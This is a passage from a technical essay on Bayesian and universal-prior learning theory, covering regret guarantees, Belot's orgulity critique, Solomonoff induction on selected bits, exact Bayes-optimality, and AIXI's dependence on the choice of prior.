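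Learnability obscures this problem because it concerns the limit as γ goes to 1. If the average regret goes to 0, then ε eventually falls below any fixed positive weight, so every hypothesis with positive weight is eventually protected. At any particular lifespan, though, ε has a definite size. An agent that expects to live a million turns and spends the first thousand on experiments that earn almost no reward has already added about 0.001 to its average regret. The designer can choose which hypotheses receive enough weight to be protected, but giving more to some means giving less to others. This tradeoff matters for the machine with 260 billion states, because few priors would give any one machine of that size appreciable weight.

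### Admitting every sequence

If every countable class leaves something out, the agent could instead use the class of all infinite binary sequences, treating each sequence as a hypothesis that predicts its own bits with certainty. This class is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight. But a regret guarantee does not need a prior and can require low regret on every sequence.

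In the X/Y task, this works. Always playing X has a regret of 0 on every sequence, so the class is learnable. If the guarantee requires a regret below 0.01 on all sequences at once, it excludes every policy that plays Y for more than a small part of its life on any of them, so there is no unexpected sequence on which a policy that meets the guarantee could fail.

Now suppose the agent must predict the next bit, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. For each sequence, some policy predicts every bit correctly, so the agent's regret equals its expected loss. If each bit is chosen by a fair coin flip, the agent guesses it correctly with probability 1/2 whatever it does, so its regret averaged over all sequences is 1/2 for every γ. If the regret went to 0 on each sequence as γ went to 1, the average would also go to 0. Since the average stays at 1/2, no family of policies learns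 this class.

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves stronger results of this kind for learners that try to predict infinite binary sequences. For every method, failure is far more common than success, and no method dominates all the others, so choosing a method means choosing which sequences to do well on.

The two tasks differ in whether the best action depends on something the agent cannot know. In the X/Y task, X is best after every history in every environment, so adding environments never creates a conflict. In the prediction task, any history can be followed by 0 or 1, which call for opposite guesses, and nothing in the history favours either. Bandits lie in between, because different slot machines call for different actions but the results gradually show which machine is better. Learning is possible when the past carries information about the best action, which it does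 not when the class contains all sequences.

Most real tasks contain some of each. Suppose the agent may guess 0 or 1, with a loss of 0 if it is right and 1/2 if it is wrong, or take a third action, Z, which always costs 1. Z is a dominated action, and no sensible agent would choose it. Yet a guarantee over all sequences cannot be used to rule it out, because no policy satisfies that guarantee in the first place. A guarantee over finite-state machines can be satisfied, but it permits Z for as long as the observations follow the square-free sequence. The class has to be narrow enough for prediction to be possible, and then it no longer protects the agent on every sequence, even from a mistake that requires no prediction to avoid. (Comparing the agent with the best fixed action, instead of the best policy of any kind, makes a guarantee on every sequence possible again.)

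### How common are the sequences on which a Bayesian fails?

In many learning problems, a Bayesian agent assigns prior probability zero to the possibility that its beliefs will fail to converge to the truth. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) argues that this confidence is a defect ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

In one of Belot's examples, an agent sees a binary sequence bit by bit and must judge whether the whole sequence is the binary expansion of a rational number. Such expansions are exactly the eventually periodic sequences, which are the ones a finite machine could produce. No finite history determines the answer, because any history can continue either way. The agent succeeds if its probability for "eventually periodic" eventually stays at or above 1/2 when the sequence is eventually periodic, and below 1/2 when it is not.

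Belot calls a prior open-minded about a hypothesis if, after every history, some continuation would bring the hypothesis's probability to at least 1/2 and another would bring it below 1/2. One prior that is open-minded about periodicity gives half its weight to a fair coin and divides the rest among all eventually periodic sequences. It is easy to construct a sequence that keeps an open-minded agent from ever settling on an answer. For this prior, the sequence follows a periodic pattern until the agent gives periodicity a probability of at least 1/2, then breaks the pattern until that probability falls below 1/2, and repeats these two steps forever.

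Belot uses topology to describe how large the set of such sequences is. The definitions can be given through a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a growing sequence. A set of sequences is meagre, or topologically negligible, if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the finished sequence out of it. A set is topologically typical if its complement is meagre. Against an open-minded agent, the second player can add a block on each turn that pushes the agent's probability above 1/2 and then below it. The probability then crosses 1/2 infinitely often, whatever the first player does, so the set of sequences on which the agent fails is topologically typical, even though the agent's own prior gives that set probability zero.

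Trying to repair the prior is like trying to add 010101… to a class of coins. An agent that is certain it is watching a fair coin fails only on the eventually periodic sequences, a countable set to which it assigns probability 0 whatever it sees. If it puts even a tiny weight on those sequences, it can recognise them, but its prior is now open-minded and it fails on a topologically typical set. Belot notes that every way of guessing, Bayesian or not, faces similar difficulties. He objects that Bayesians must still be certain they will succeed, which makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

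Closed-minded priors also fail. Belot describes a forecaster who announces the chance of snow each day. In the long run, the average forecast on days when it was 50% or more should match the frequency of snow on those days, and the same should hold for the remaining days. Every Bayesian forecaster assigns probability 1 to passing this test, but fails it on a topologically typical set of sequences. The proof uses the diagonal construction's rule that it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

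The most common reply is that topological typicality has little to do with what will happen. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, quotes Simon Huttegger's argument that topology deals with closeness and limits, while probability deals with rational belief, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. For example, a fair coin's share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, yet the sequences with this property are meagre. The second player can always add enough tails to bring the share of heads close to 0, then enough heads to bring it close to 1. In a topologically typical sequence, the share of heads swings between these extremes forever.

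In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018) use this to argue against Belot that the topological standard defeats itself, because it forces an agent to hold extreme opinions in advance about how frequencies will behave. Nielsen and Stewart (2019) reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that this version of the argument relies on stronger conditions than any Belot endorses, and that a more convincing version exists.

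Others accept the complaint and give up countable additivity, the standard rule that the probability of a countable collection of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Adam Elga pointed out that the convergence theorems depend on this rule. With a weaker rule that covers only finite collections, an agent can give its own failure a positive probability. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) objects that this modesty may be empty. In some of the proposed cases, the agent is sure to become certain in the end, either of the truth or of a falsehood, and cannot tell which has happened. It then acts on its certainty just as an immodest agent would, even though it admitted at the start that it might fail. If the aim is an agent that behaves more carefully, this seems a decisive objection to those cases.

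Zaffora Blando sets the dispute aside and asks which problems give rise to it. If the agent is estimating a quantity that a long enough history determines to any desired precision, and its prior gives every finite history a positive probability, its estimates converge to the truth on every sequence. The same is true of any yes-or-no question that a fixed number of observations can answer. But every sufficiently complex class of problems includes some for which the agent fails to converge to the truth on a typical set of sequences.

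Huttegger's reply seems right about likelihood. Few real processes have frequencies that swing between 0 and 1 forever, so Belot's result is poor evidence that a Bayesian agent will probably fail. But the agent's own certainty of success is not good evidence either, because it comes from the same prior that may be wrong about which sequences are improbable. In an environment outside the hypothesis class, the real chance of meeting a sequence on which the agent fails depends on the process that generates the observations, which neither the prior nor the topology describes.

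## What does the universal prior guarantee on sequences no computable hypothesis expects?

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It includes the sequences that coin and finite-state models predict poorly, such as 010101… and the square-free sequence. It leaves out only the sequences that no program can generate, and some of its guarantees extend to parts of these.

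### A prior over programs

Imagine a computer that reads fair coin flips as its program and prints bits as it goes, without ever taking one back. The computer is universal, so with the right opening instructions it can imitate any other machine of this kind. The universal prior gives a string x the probability M(x) that the computer's output begins with x. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so

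M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over all programs p that print x, each cut off at the point where x is complete. Strings with short programs therefore get high probabilities.

Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, also define the universal prior M as a mixture of every hypothesis whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, each weighted by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest program. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor, so M(x) is at least a constant times 2⁻ᴷ · P(x) for every such hypothesis P. Most of the universal prior's guarantees follow from this inequality.

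M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x), because some programs print a few bits and then halt, or run forever without printing more. M is therefore not quite a probability distribution. If M(x) is 0.01, M(x0) is 0.006 and M(x1) is 0.002, the forecast is 60% for 0 and 20% for 1, and the other 20% is the chance that no further bit arrives. Solomonoff's normalised version divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x), which gives 75% and 25%.

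Putnam's diagonal argument implies that no computer can calculate these forecasts exactly. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who uses estimates instead must decide when to stop refining them, and if a program makes that decision, Putnam's argument applies to the resulting estimates too.

### Guarantees for computable hypotheses

Solomonoff's main theorem is the familiar convergence result for a class that contains the truth. If the observations come from a computable hypothesis P, the forecasts of M converge to those of P with probability 1. The expected sum of the squared differences between the two sets of forecasts over an infinite run is at most ½ ln(1/w), where w is the weight of P in M. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this bound is about 35.

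Hutter and Muchnik also bound the chance of an unusually slow start. They measure the gap between two forecasts by the Hellinger distance, which is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%. With a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the expected number of turns with a gap of at least 0.01 is at most about 6,900, and the chance of more than 9,000 such turns is below one in 20,000.

The bound for a single computable sequence is easy to derive. Suppose a program of k bits prints the sequence, and let pₙ be the probability that M gives to the correct nth bit after the earlier ones. The product p₁p₂…pₙ is at least M of the first n bits, which never falls below a constant times 2⁻ᵏ. Since 1 − p is at most ln(1/p), the total error satisfies

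(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) + … ≤ k ln 2 + a constant,

a bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, take as their starting point. The same product limits the number of wrong guesses. If the agent always guesses the more likely bit, then each wrong guess means that the correct bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so the product at least halves. This can happen at most k times, plus a constant, in an endless run.

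The universal prior M assigns every initial segment of a sequence a probability above some fixed positive number if and only if the sequence is computable. Schubert (1977), in *Predictability and Randomness*, traces this result to a 1956 paper by de Leeuw and others on probabilistic machines, and credits Leonid Levin with interpreting it in terms of prediction. The bound for computable sequences is immediate, because a k-bit program for the sequence keeps M above a constant times 2⁻ᵏ on every initial segment.

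For the other direction, suppose M of the first n bits of x falls towards a limit c above 0 as n grows. Pick a fraction q between c/2 and c, and a position N where M of the first N bits is below 2q. Among all strings of a given greater length that begin with these N bits, at most one can have a probability above q, because two would add up to more than 2q. The prefix of x of that length always has a probability above q. A program that contains q and the first N bits can therefore compute the rest of x by refining its estimates of M until the estimate for one string of the required length exceeds q.

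By the earlier test, a policy that plays Y for as long as the observations match x learns the class of all computable hypotheses if and only if x is incomputable. If an agent is guaranteed to learn this class and has a long enough lifetime, it can fail persistently only on incomputable sequences.

### Protection for about twenty bits

The protection is much weaker at any finite lifespan. For a hypothesis whose shortest program has k bits, the earlier bound of ε/w on the regret of a policy within ε of Bayes-optimal becomes about 2ᵏ · ε.

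If an agent comes within one part in a million of the optimum, its regret under an environment with a 10-bit program is at most about 0.001. The bound rises to 0.03 for 15 bits and 0.52 for 19 bits. At 20 bits it passes 1, the highest possible regret, so it no longer excludes anything. Twenty bits is less than three typed characters, and few interesting environments have programs that short.

Each further bit of program length requires the agent to be twice as close to optimal. To protect an environment with a 200-bit program, ε would have to be below 2⁻²⁰⁰. Wasting just the first turn on an experiment reduces the agent's value by 1 − γ, so an agent that does this would need an expected life of more than 10⁶⁰ turns to come that close.

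The choice of universal computer matters a lot here. Any two universal computers can imitate each other, so the lengths they assign to a hypothesis differ by at most a fixed number of bits. Theorists usually ignore this constant because it does not grow with the length of the sequence, but 20 bits is enough to move an environment from full protection to none. Sterkenburg notes that switching computers can change the probability of any given sequence by an arbitrarily large factor. A designer could therefore choose a computer on which the important environments have very short programs, but would have to know beforehand which environments those are.

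### When only half the bits follow a rule

An incomputable sequence may still be partly predictable. Suppose every even-numbered bit copies the odd-numbered bit before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11…, and the odd bits come from a source that no computable hypothesis describes. (If the odd bits were fair coin flips, a computable hypothesis would describe the whole sequence, and Solomonoff's theorem would apply.) The copying is easy to notice, but M's ordinary guarantees don't cover the even bits because none of its hypotheses accounts for the whole sequence.

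*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives a practical reason to care about sequences that no computable hypothesis expects. In a stream of images of handwritten characters, each followed by its correct label, the rule that connects images to labels may be fairly simple, but the source of the images may have no simple or even computable description.

They proved that the normalised version of M does learn such rules. A rule can be any computable procedure that reads each history and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If it makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, the probabilities that normalised M assigns to those bits converge to 1.

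The proof compares M with m(x), the probability that a computer prints exactly x and then halts. The proof then considers a history after which the rule makes a prediction.

1. Some programs print this history followed by the wrong bit. Because the rule is computable, another program can monitor their output and halt at the first violation. This turns them into programs that print exactly that string, so M of the wrong continuation is at most a constant times m of it.
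2. Flipping the last bit of a finished string takes only a few extra instructions, so m gives the right and wrong continuations similar probabilities, up to a constant.
3. Along any infinite sequence, m becomes negligible compared with M, roughly because a program that halts must also specify where to stop.

The wrong continuation therefore becomes negligible compared with the right one.

For the third step, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished result that four other mathematicians had shared privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, but they have now proved the convergence by a different method that also bounds the errors.

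The plain, unnormalised M can fail to converge even on copied bits. Suppose a program takes a number n and builds a string z, starting from the empty string. Whenever its estimates of M show that one continuation has a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, it adds the other bit. Each added bit rules out a continuation with probability above 2⁻ⁿ, so the program must eventually stop adding bits, leaving a z with neither continuation above 2⁻ⁿ. But z is fairly probable, because the program needs only n to produce it, and n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits to specify. For n = 50, and ignoring constants, M(z) is about one in 2,500, while its two continuations have a combined probability below 10⁻¹⁴, because nearly all the programs that print z, counted by weight, never print another bit.

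Lattimore and colleagues join many such strings together and double every bit. On the resulting sequence, the probability that M gives to the copied bit falls short of 1 by a fixed margin infinitely often. M assigns the missing probability to the possibility that the sequence ends. The wrong bit's probability still goes to zero, since it is never higher than under the normalised version, so an agent that guesses the more likely bit will eventually copy correctly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov suspect that only some versions of M have this shortfall.

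### How fast the rule sinks in

The universal prior's total error has a finite bound on any sequence that is computable as a whole. Lattimore and colleagues hoped for a similar bound when only some bits follow a rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved in October 2026 that no such bound exists, even for the rule "every even bit is 0". On strings that obey this rule, the total error at the even positions can exceed any fixed limit as the strings get longer. This error grows slowly, at a rate of at least log N/(log log N)² for certain strings of N bits.

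The sum of the squared errors does have a finite bound. These two results are compatible because small errors shrink when squared. If the errors were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their total would pass 14 after a million predictions and grow without limit, but the sum of their squares would never reach 1.65. A finite sum of squares also means finitely many wrong guesses, since each wrong guess requires an error of at least 1/2.

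Bauwens and Kuznetsov derive the bound from a game between two players, each with one unit of probability. Alice places weights on finite strings. Each weight represents the probability that M assigns to breaking the rule at that string. Bob distributes his probability along the branches that obey the rule and tries to keep Alice's weights small compared with his own. In a simplified version, Alice wins if there are C strings, each extending the last, at which her weight is more than 1/C of Bob's.

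Whenever such a chain appears, Bob sends just enough probability along it to break it. An amount δ counts at all C strings at once, so it reduces Alice's excess by δ/C at each of them, or δ in total. Her total excess never exceeds one unit, so Bob never runs out of probability. The full proof runs many versions of this strategy at once, with different thresholds. Because Bob's strategy is computable, M contains the distribution he ends up with, at a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ for a rule with a k-bit program.

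That small weight makes the bound on the squared errors grow exponentially, roughly as 4ᵏ times a power of k. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound is possible for every rule, but they proved one for classification, where the agent repeatedly sees an input and must predict its label. If a k-bit program computes the correct classifier within a fixed time limit, then for any sequence of inputs the sum of squared errors is at most k³, up to a constant and a power of log k.

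Their argument adapts the standard halving algorithm. The agent starts with about 2ᵏ candidate classifiers and follows the majority of those that have been right so far. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half the remaining candidates drop out, so this can happen only about k times. The argument works because all classifiers predict at the same positions, which rules in general need not do.

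Even in classification, the total error grows without limit for some inputs when the correct label is always 0. If the predictor instead treats the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels, the total error is again at most k ln 2 plus a constant. AIXI treats its own actions this way. For observations, though, someone has to specify in advance which parts are inputs and which are labels, while the original M can find the predictable bits without this specification.

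### Noisy rules and incomplete models

All these results require a rule that never fails, though they still apply if there are finitely many exceptions, because a slightly longer program can list them. But if each even bit copies its predecessor with a probability of only 90%, the exceptions continue forever and no program can list them all. Lattimore and colleagues left this case open and thought it would probably need a different approach. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorems do not resolve it, since they also require exact rules.

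Another kind of forecaster can handle noise. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) replaces hypotheses that describe the whole sequence with incomplete models, which describe only some of its regularities. Formally, an incomplete model is a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences that contains every mixture of its members. For example, the model "every even bit copies the one before" is the set of all distributions under which this always happens, whatever they imply about the odd bits.

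Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster that learns every true model on the list, even when several are true at once. A model is true if the real distribution belongs to it, and the forecasts then converge to that model with probability 1.

The forecasts work like prices in a betting market. Each incomplete model has gamblers who bet against forecasts that conflict with it. Their bets are profitable on average under every distribution in the model. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the gamblers together make no net profit, whatever happens next, so no single gambler can make an unlimited profit. If the forecasts kept conflicting with a true model, its gamblers would keep winning, so the conflicts must fade.

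In the copying example, the forecaster's probability that the next pair of bits will match goes to 1, and so does its probability for the pair any fixed number of steps ahead. The odd bits can follow any process, including one that reacts to the forecasts. The rule can also be probabilistic, such as "copies the previous bit with probability 90%". Another of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations, each with a probability that is always at least 10%. This describes any process seen through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time.

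These forecasts are less reliable over long horizons than those of a Bayesian whose class contains the truth, because such a Bayesian's forecasts converge for the whole infinite future at once. Kosoy also sets aside how much computation is needed, and the guarantee doesn't cover regularities missing from the list. But the list can be much less detailed than a class of complete hypotheses, since nobody has to describe where the odd bits come from. That seems to be an advantage for an agent in a world too complicated to model fully.

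An agent can forecast the even bits accurately and still act badly. Suppose a policy for the X/Y task must meet a learning guarantee over all computable hypotheses. A policy that plays Y whenever the even bits have all been copies violates the guarantee, because one hypothesis generates the odd bits with a fair coin and copies them, and under that hypothesis the policy plays Y forever. But a policy can satisfy the guarantee and still play Y on every turn along one particular incomputable sequence of copied pairs, even though the normalised forecasts for the even bits approach certainty on that sequence.

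### What "with probability 1" leaves out

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1, which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. Every infinite sequence of fair coin flips has probability zero, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence on any particular one. One might hope that the exceptions are all obviously unusual, like an endless run of heads.

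Martin-Löf randomness makes "unusual" precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a hypothesis if it passes every effective statistical test, such as having the right long-run frequencies. Equivalently, M never gives its initial segments more than some constant multiple of the probability that the hypothesis gives them. Under the hypothesis, the random sequences have a total probability of 1. One might expect M to converge on all of them.

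Hutter and Muchnik showed that some versions of M do not. They build a sequence α using a method similar to the diagonal construction. At position n, they add a 0 if the resulting string has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ under M, and otherwise they add a 1. In the second case, the string ending in 1 has probability below 2⁻ⁿ, because the probabilities of the two continuations sum to at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. So M never gives the first n bits of α a higher probability than the fair coin does, which makes α random for the fair coin.

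To disrupt the forecasts, they then add a distribution that spreads probability evenly, as a fair coin does, but only over sequences that come before α in dictionary order. When the next bit of α is 0, any sequence that has matched α so far and comes before it must also continue with 0, so the new distribution gives 0 a probability of 1. Mixing eight parts of this distribution with one part of M produces another universal prior, since the mixture still contains M. Wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, this prior gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, while the fair coin gives it 1/2. This pattern occurs at about a quarter of positions, so the forecasts never converge to the coin's.

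The failure is limited, because the prior's total logarithmic loss on α always stays within a constant of the fair coin's, even though its individual forecasts never converge. At the positions just described, the forecast favours the bit that actually comes next. Because α is random, the prior's net gain over the coin cannot exceed a constant, so losses elsewhere must offset these gains. Its net loss relative to the coin is also bounded, because the prior is universal.

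Later work shows that every universal prior has this problem. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) describes a 2015 result by Lattimore and Hutter that for every universal mixture, there is a random sequence of fair coin flips, which depends on the mixture, on which its forecasts fail to converge. Saarinen extends this result and Hutter and Muchnik's from the fair coin to any computable hypothesis under which the probability of each bit always stays at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, such as a coin with a 70% chance of heads.

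Removing hypotheses from a mixture can extend the guarantee to more sequences. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a narrower mixture that, for every computable hypothesis, converges on every sequence random under that hypothesis. It includes all the computable probability distributions, but among the defective ones, which lose probability along the way, it includes only those that give zero probability to all sufficiently long strings. It doesn't cover everything that M covers, and Hutter and Muchnik could not establish how quickly it converges.

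Sequences like α are artificial, and an agent is unlikely to meet one by accident. A more practical limitation is that "with probability 1" means probability 1 under a hypothesis. If no computable hypothesis describes the real process, an event that has probability zero under all of them may be certain to happen. The results on copied bits avoid this problem because they hold on every sequence that obeys the rule, however improbable. Outside such regularities, even the choice of universal prior can matter forever. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

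## Does exact Bayes-optimality remove failure modes?

A learning guarantee allows a small expected loss, so a policy can meet the guarantee and still have failure modes that add less than the allowed amount. A Bayes-optimal policy has no such allowance, because no policy has a lower expected loss under the mixture. Exact optimality therefore removes some failure modes, including the one on 010101…. But it also makes the agent act on its posterior, the weights it gives the hypotheses after updating, and a strange history can leave the posterior badly wrong.

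### No history is too rare to count

A Bayes-optimal policy is a best response to the posterior after every history it has a positive probability of reaching under the mixture. Suppose instead that, after some such history h of n turns, another continuation had an expected loss lower by δ under the posterior at h. Switching to that continuation after h would lower the policy's total expected loss by P(h) · γⁿ · δ. This reduction is positive, however small, so the original policy would not be optimal.

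*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, puts this in terms of planning. Reaching a history does not change what the Bayes-optimal policy had planned to do there, so an agent that plans its whole life in advance and one that replans every turn can follow the same policy. (This relies on discounting that stays consistent over time, as ours does.)

Exact Bayes-optimality does not constrain what a policy does after a history with a mixture probability of 0, where Bayes' rule would divide by zero. If the class contains only periodic sequences, there are many such histories, and nothing the policy does after them affects its expected loss. Adding a fair coin with a prior weight of one in a million gives every history a positive probability, because the coin can produce any finite sequence.

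### A theorem about dominated actions

Matolcsi uses this strictness to prove that a Bayes-optimal policy never plays a dominated action, whatever it observes, even if the true environment is outside the hypothesis class. This holds when the loss on each turn depends only on that turn's action and observation, every hypothesis is oblivious, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability.

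To see why, suppose a policy sometimes plays a dominated action b after some history h of n turns that it can reach, although another action, a, costs less whatever the observation. Change the policy in one respect. Whenever it would have played b at h, it plays a instead, and then carries on exactly as if it had played b. Because every hypothesis is oblivious, all later observations keep their probabilities, so the later actions and losses do too. Only the loss on the current turn changes. It falls by at least d, the smallest gap between the two actions' costs over the finite set of possible observations. If the policy played b with probability q, its total expected loss falls by at least

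(1 − γ) · γⁿ · P(h) · q · d,

which is positive, so the original policy was not optimal.

Suppose an agent in the X/Y task is certain that it is watching a fair coin, and γ is 0.9999. If it plays Y once, after a thousand alternating observations, its expected loss rises by about 8 × 10⁻³⁰⁶, and it is no longer exactly Bayes-optimal.

The proof doesn't depend on the true environment, so the agent avoids Y on the square-free sequence, on incomputable sequences, and on sequences designed against its prior. It also avoids the dominated action Z in the guessing task, which a learning guarantee over finite-state machines could not ensure. But the theorem doesn't apply to the guesses, because neither guess is dominated. The diagonal sequence always continues with the bit that a Bayes-optimal agent considers less likely, so it guesses wrong whenever its forecast isn't tied.

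The proof fails if even one hypothesis lets actions influence observations, since replacing b with a could then change everything the agent sees afterwards. This doesn't matter in the plain X/Y task, where always playing X incurs no loss under any hypothesis, but it does once observations carry losses of their own. Suppose the agent also loses 10 whenever it observes a 1. If playing Y now reduced the chance of a 1 on the next turn by 20 percentage points, it would prevent an average loss of 2 and add a loss of only 1. The agent therefore can't reject Y by comparing losses within a single turn. It has to use its posterior to judge whether Y has useful side effects, even if the real environment is oblivious.

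### Why nearly optimal is not enough

Few agents could be exactly optimal. Leike's thesis describes Bayesian methods as often requiring too much computation to be practical. Bandits are an exception, because John Gittins showed in 1979 how to find the optimal policy by computing one number for each arm separately.

A policy that is only near-optimal can still have these failure modes. If all the hypotheses are coins, the policy that switches permanently to Y after thirty alternating observations is still within a billionth of optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy within ε of optimal at the start need not be within ε later.

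One could instead require near-optimality after every history, as Mailath and colleagues propose, and judge it by the posterior at that point. This excludes the permanent switch to Y, which is far from optimal when judged from the thirty-first turn, but it allows the policy that plays Y for as long as the observations alternate. Even after a thousand alternating observations, an agent certain of a fair coin gives the pattern an even chance of continuing at each turn. It expects to play Y about twice more, which lowers its expected return by about 0.0002 when γ is 0.9999. So this policy is within about 0.0002 of optimal after every history, yet it plays Y forever on 010101….

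To stop the agent from choosing Y outright, the tolerance after every history must be below 1 − γ, the value lost by playing Y once. Here that is 0.0001. This seems achievable, since the agent only has to notice on each turn that Y is worse than X. A tolerance measured from the start of the agent's life would have to be below 10⁻³⁰⁵ to rule out the same mistake on turn 1,001.

### What the agent believes after a rare history

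Once side effects are possible, the agent's behaviour depends on which hypothesis dominates the posterior. Updating depends only on likelihood ratios, so a hypothesis that gave the history a tiny probability can still dominate if the others gave it a far smaller one.

Suppose the observations spell out a 100-bit message. One hypothesis has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ but gives this message a probability of 10⁻³. Each of the others gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Prior weight times probability is 10⁻⁹ for the first hypothesis and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for all the others together. The first hypothesis therefore gets all but about 8 parts in 10²² of the posterior.

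A much shorter message would have been enough. If the first hypothesis assigns a k-bit message a probability of 10⁻³ and the others assign it 2⁻ᵏ, the first hypothesis has a posterior weight of about 0.1% after 20 bits, 50% after 30 and 99.9% after 40.

The agent is right to update this way if the true environment is in the class. Otherwise, the update can mislead it, because evidence for one of a hypothesis's predictions also raises the agent's confidence in the others. Suppose the favoured hypothesis also implies that playing Y will lead to good observations. The agent is now almost certain of this, although it has never seen Y have any effect. Another hypothesis might give the message the same probability but predict the opposite effect for Y. Seeing the message leaves the relative weights of these two hypotheses where the prior set them. After a rare history, the agent's choice of action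 may therefore depend on a small detail of the prior that its designer never thought about.

### False promises in Morse code

Matolcsi turns this into an example in which a Bayes-optimal agent keeps playing a dominated action. The losses are those of the X/Y task, plus 10 for each observation of 1. (Dividing all losses by 11 would fit them to the usual scale without changing any decision.) The real environment is oblivious, so the agent should always play X. But the agent doesn't know the environment is oblivious, and under some of its hypotheses, playing Y can make 0s more likely.

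At first the agent tries both actions and finds no connection between its actions and its observations. Before it can settle on X, the observations start to repeat a message in Morse code. The message says that the agent's actions have made no difference so far, but promises 1,000 turns of 0s if the agent plays Y until turn 1,000. The agent obeys, but the 0s don't come. A new message then apologises for the lie and promises 10,000 turns of 0s if the agent plays Y until turn 10,000, and the agent obeys again.

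The agent does so because of an unusual prior. For each n, there is a hypothesis under which the messages continue until turn 10ⁿ and the promise due on that turn is kept. Suppose each of these hypotheses has half the prior weight of the one before, and all other hypotheses make Morse code extremely improbable. A broken promise refutes one hypothesis, but the next one then has as much weight as all the later ones together. The agent therefore gives every new promise a probability of about one half, however many it has seen broken.

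Matolcsi estimates how long this can last. Playing Y on turn t costs 1 now and, with probability one half, replaces a 1 with a 0 at around turn 10t, which saves 10. The exchange is worthwhile as long as 5 · γ⁹ᵗ is greater than 1, so the agent accepts it until about

t = ln 5 / (9 · (1 − γ)),

or 18% of its expected lifespan. That is turn 1,800 when γ is 0.9999 and turn 179,000 when γ is 0.999999. Playing Y for that long adds about 0.16 to the total loss, where playing Y forever would add 1, and a longer life does not reduce this share.

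The estimate evaluates each play of Y separately. If the agent gets the promised reward only by completing every play, it may obey for much longer, because with each play it has less left to give up and the reward gets closer. With γ at 0.9999, an agent that otherwise expects only 1s would accept the promise made at turn 1,000 and then play Y until turn 10,000, its entire expected lifespan.

None of this involves a trap in the formal sense. Under each hypothesis, the agent's actions matter only for a fixed number of turns, which become a negligible share of its lifetime as γ goes to 1. The class is therefore learnable, and the Bayes-optimal policies learn it. But the class doesn't include the environment in which every promise is false. A longer lifetime doesn't help the agent there because it also brings more promises.

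Adding the missing environment to the class helps, but very slowly. Suppose the hypothesis that all the promises are false has a prior weight of one in a thousand. Even an extremely patient agent then obeys twelve promises before the probability that the next one is true drops below a tenth and obeying is no longer worthwhile. The twelfth promise falls due at turn 10¹⁴.

The prior in this example is contrived, and Matolcsi doubts that a simplicity prior would behave so badly. Under such a prior, a program that rewards the agent for following the instructions in the messages should not be much more probable than one that rewards it for doing the opposite. The universal prior's success on selected bits is also encouraging, but that result is only about prediction. Matolcsi leaves open whether an agent with a universal prior over environments without traps would learn to play X in every oblivious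 environment.

### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a universal prior over interactive environments. The prior has the same form as Solomonoff's, except that the programs also read the agent's actions:

ξ(observations, given actions) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over all programs p that print those observations when they receive those actions one at a time. Each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and AIXI maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards under ξ.

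In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI complete and "essentially uniquely defined", in contrast to Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. But AIXI still requires choosing a universal computer. For prediction, this choice changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

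They start with any computable policy and a small number ε. They define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then mix one part of this environment with ε parts of the ordinary mixture. The result, which they call a dogmatic prior, is still universal because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

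While the agent follows the policy, both components give its observations the same probability, so those observations never change the components' weights. If ε is 0.01, the hell environment keeps 99% of the weight. Any departure then has an expected average reward of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if, under the ordinary mixture, it would be expected to bring the highest possible reward on every turn. Following the policy is therefore the only optimal action as long as the policy's expected average reward is above 0.01.

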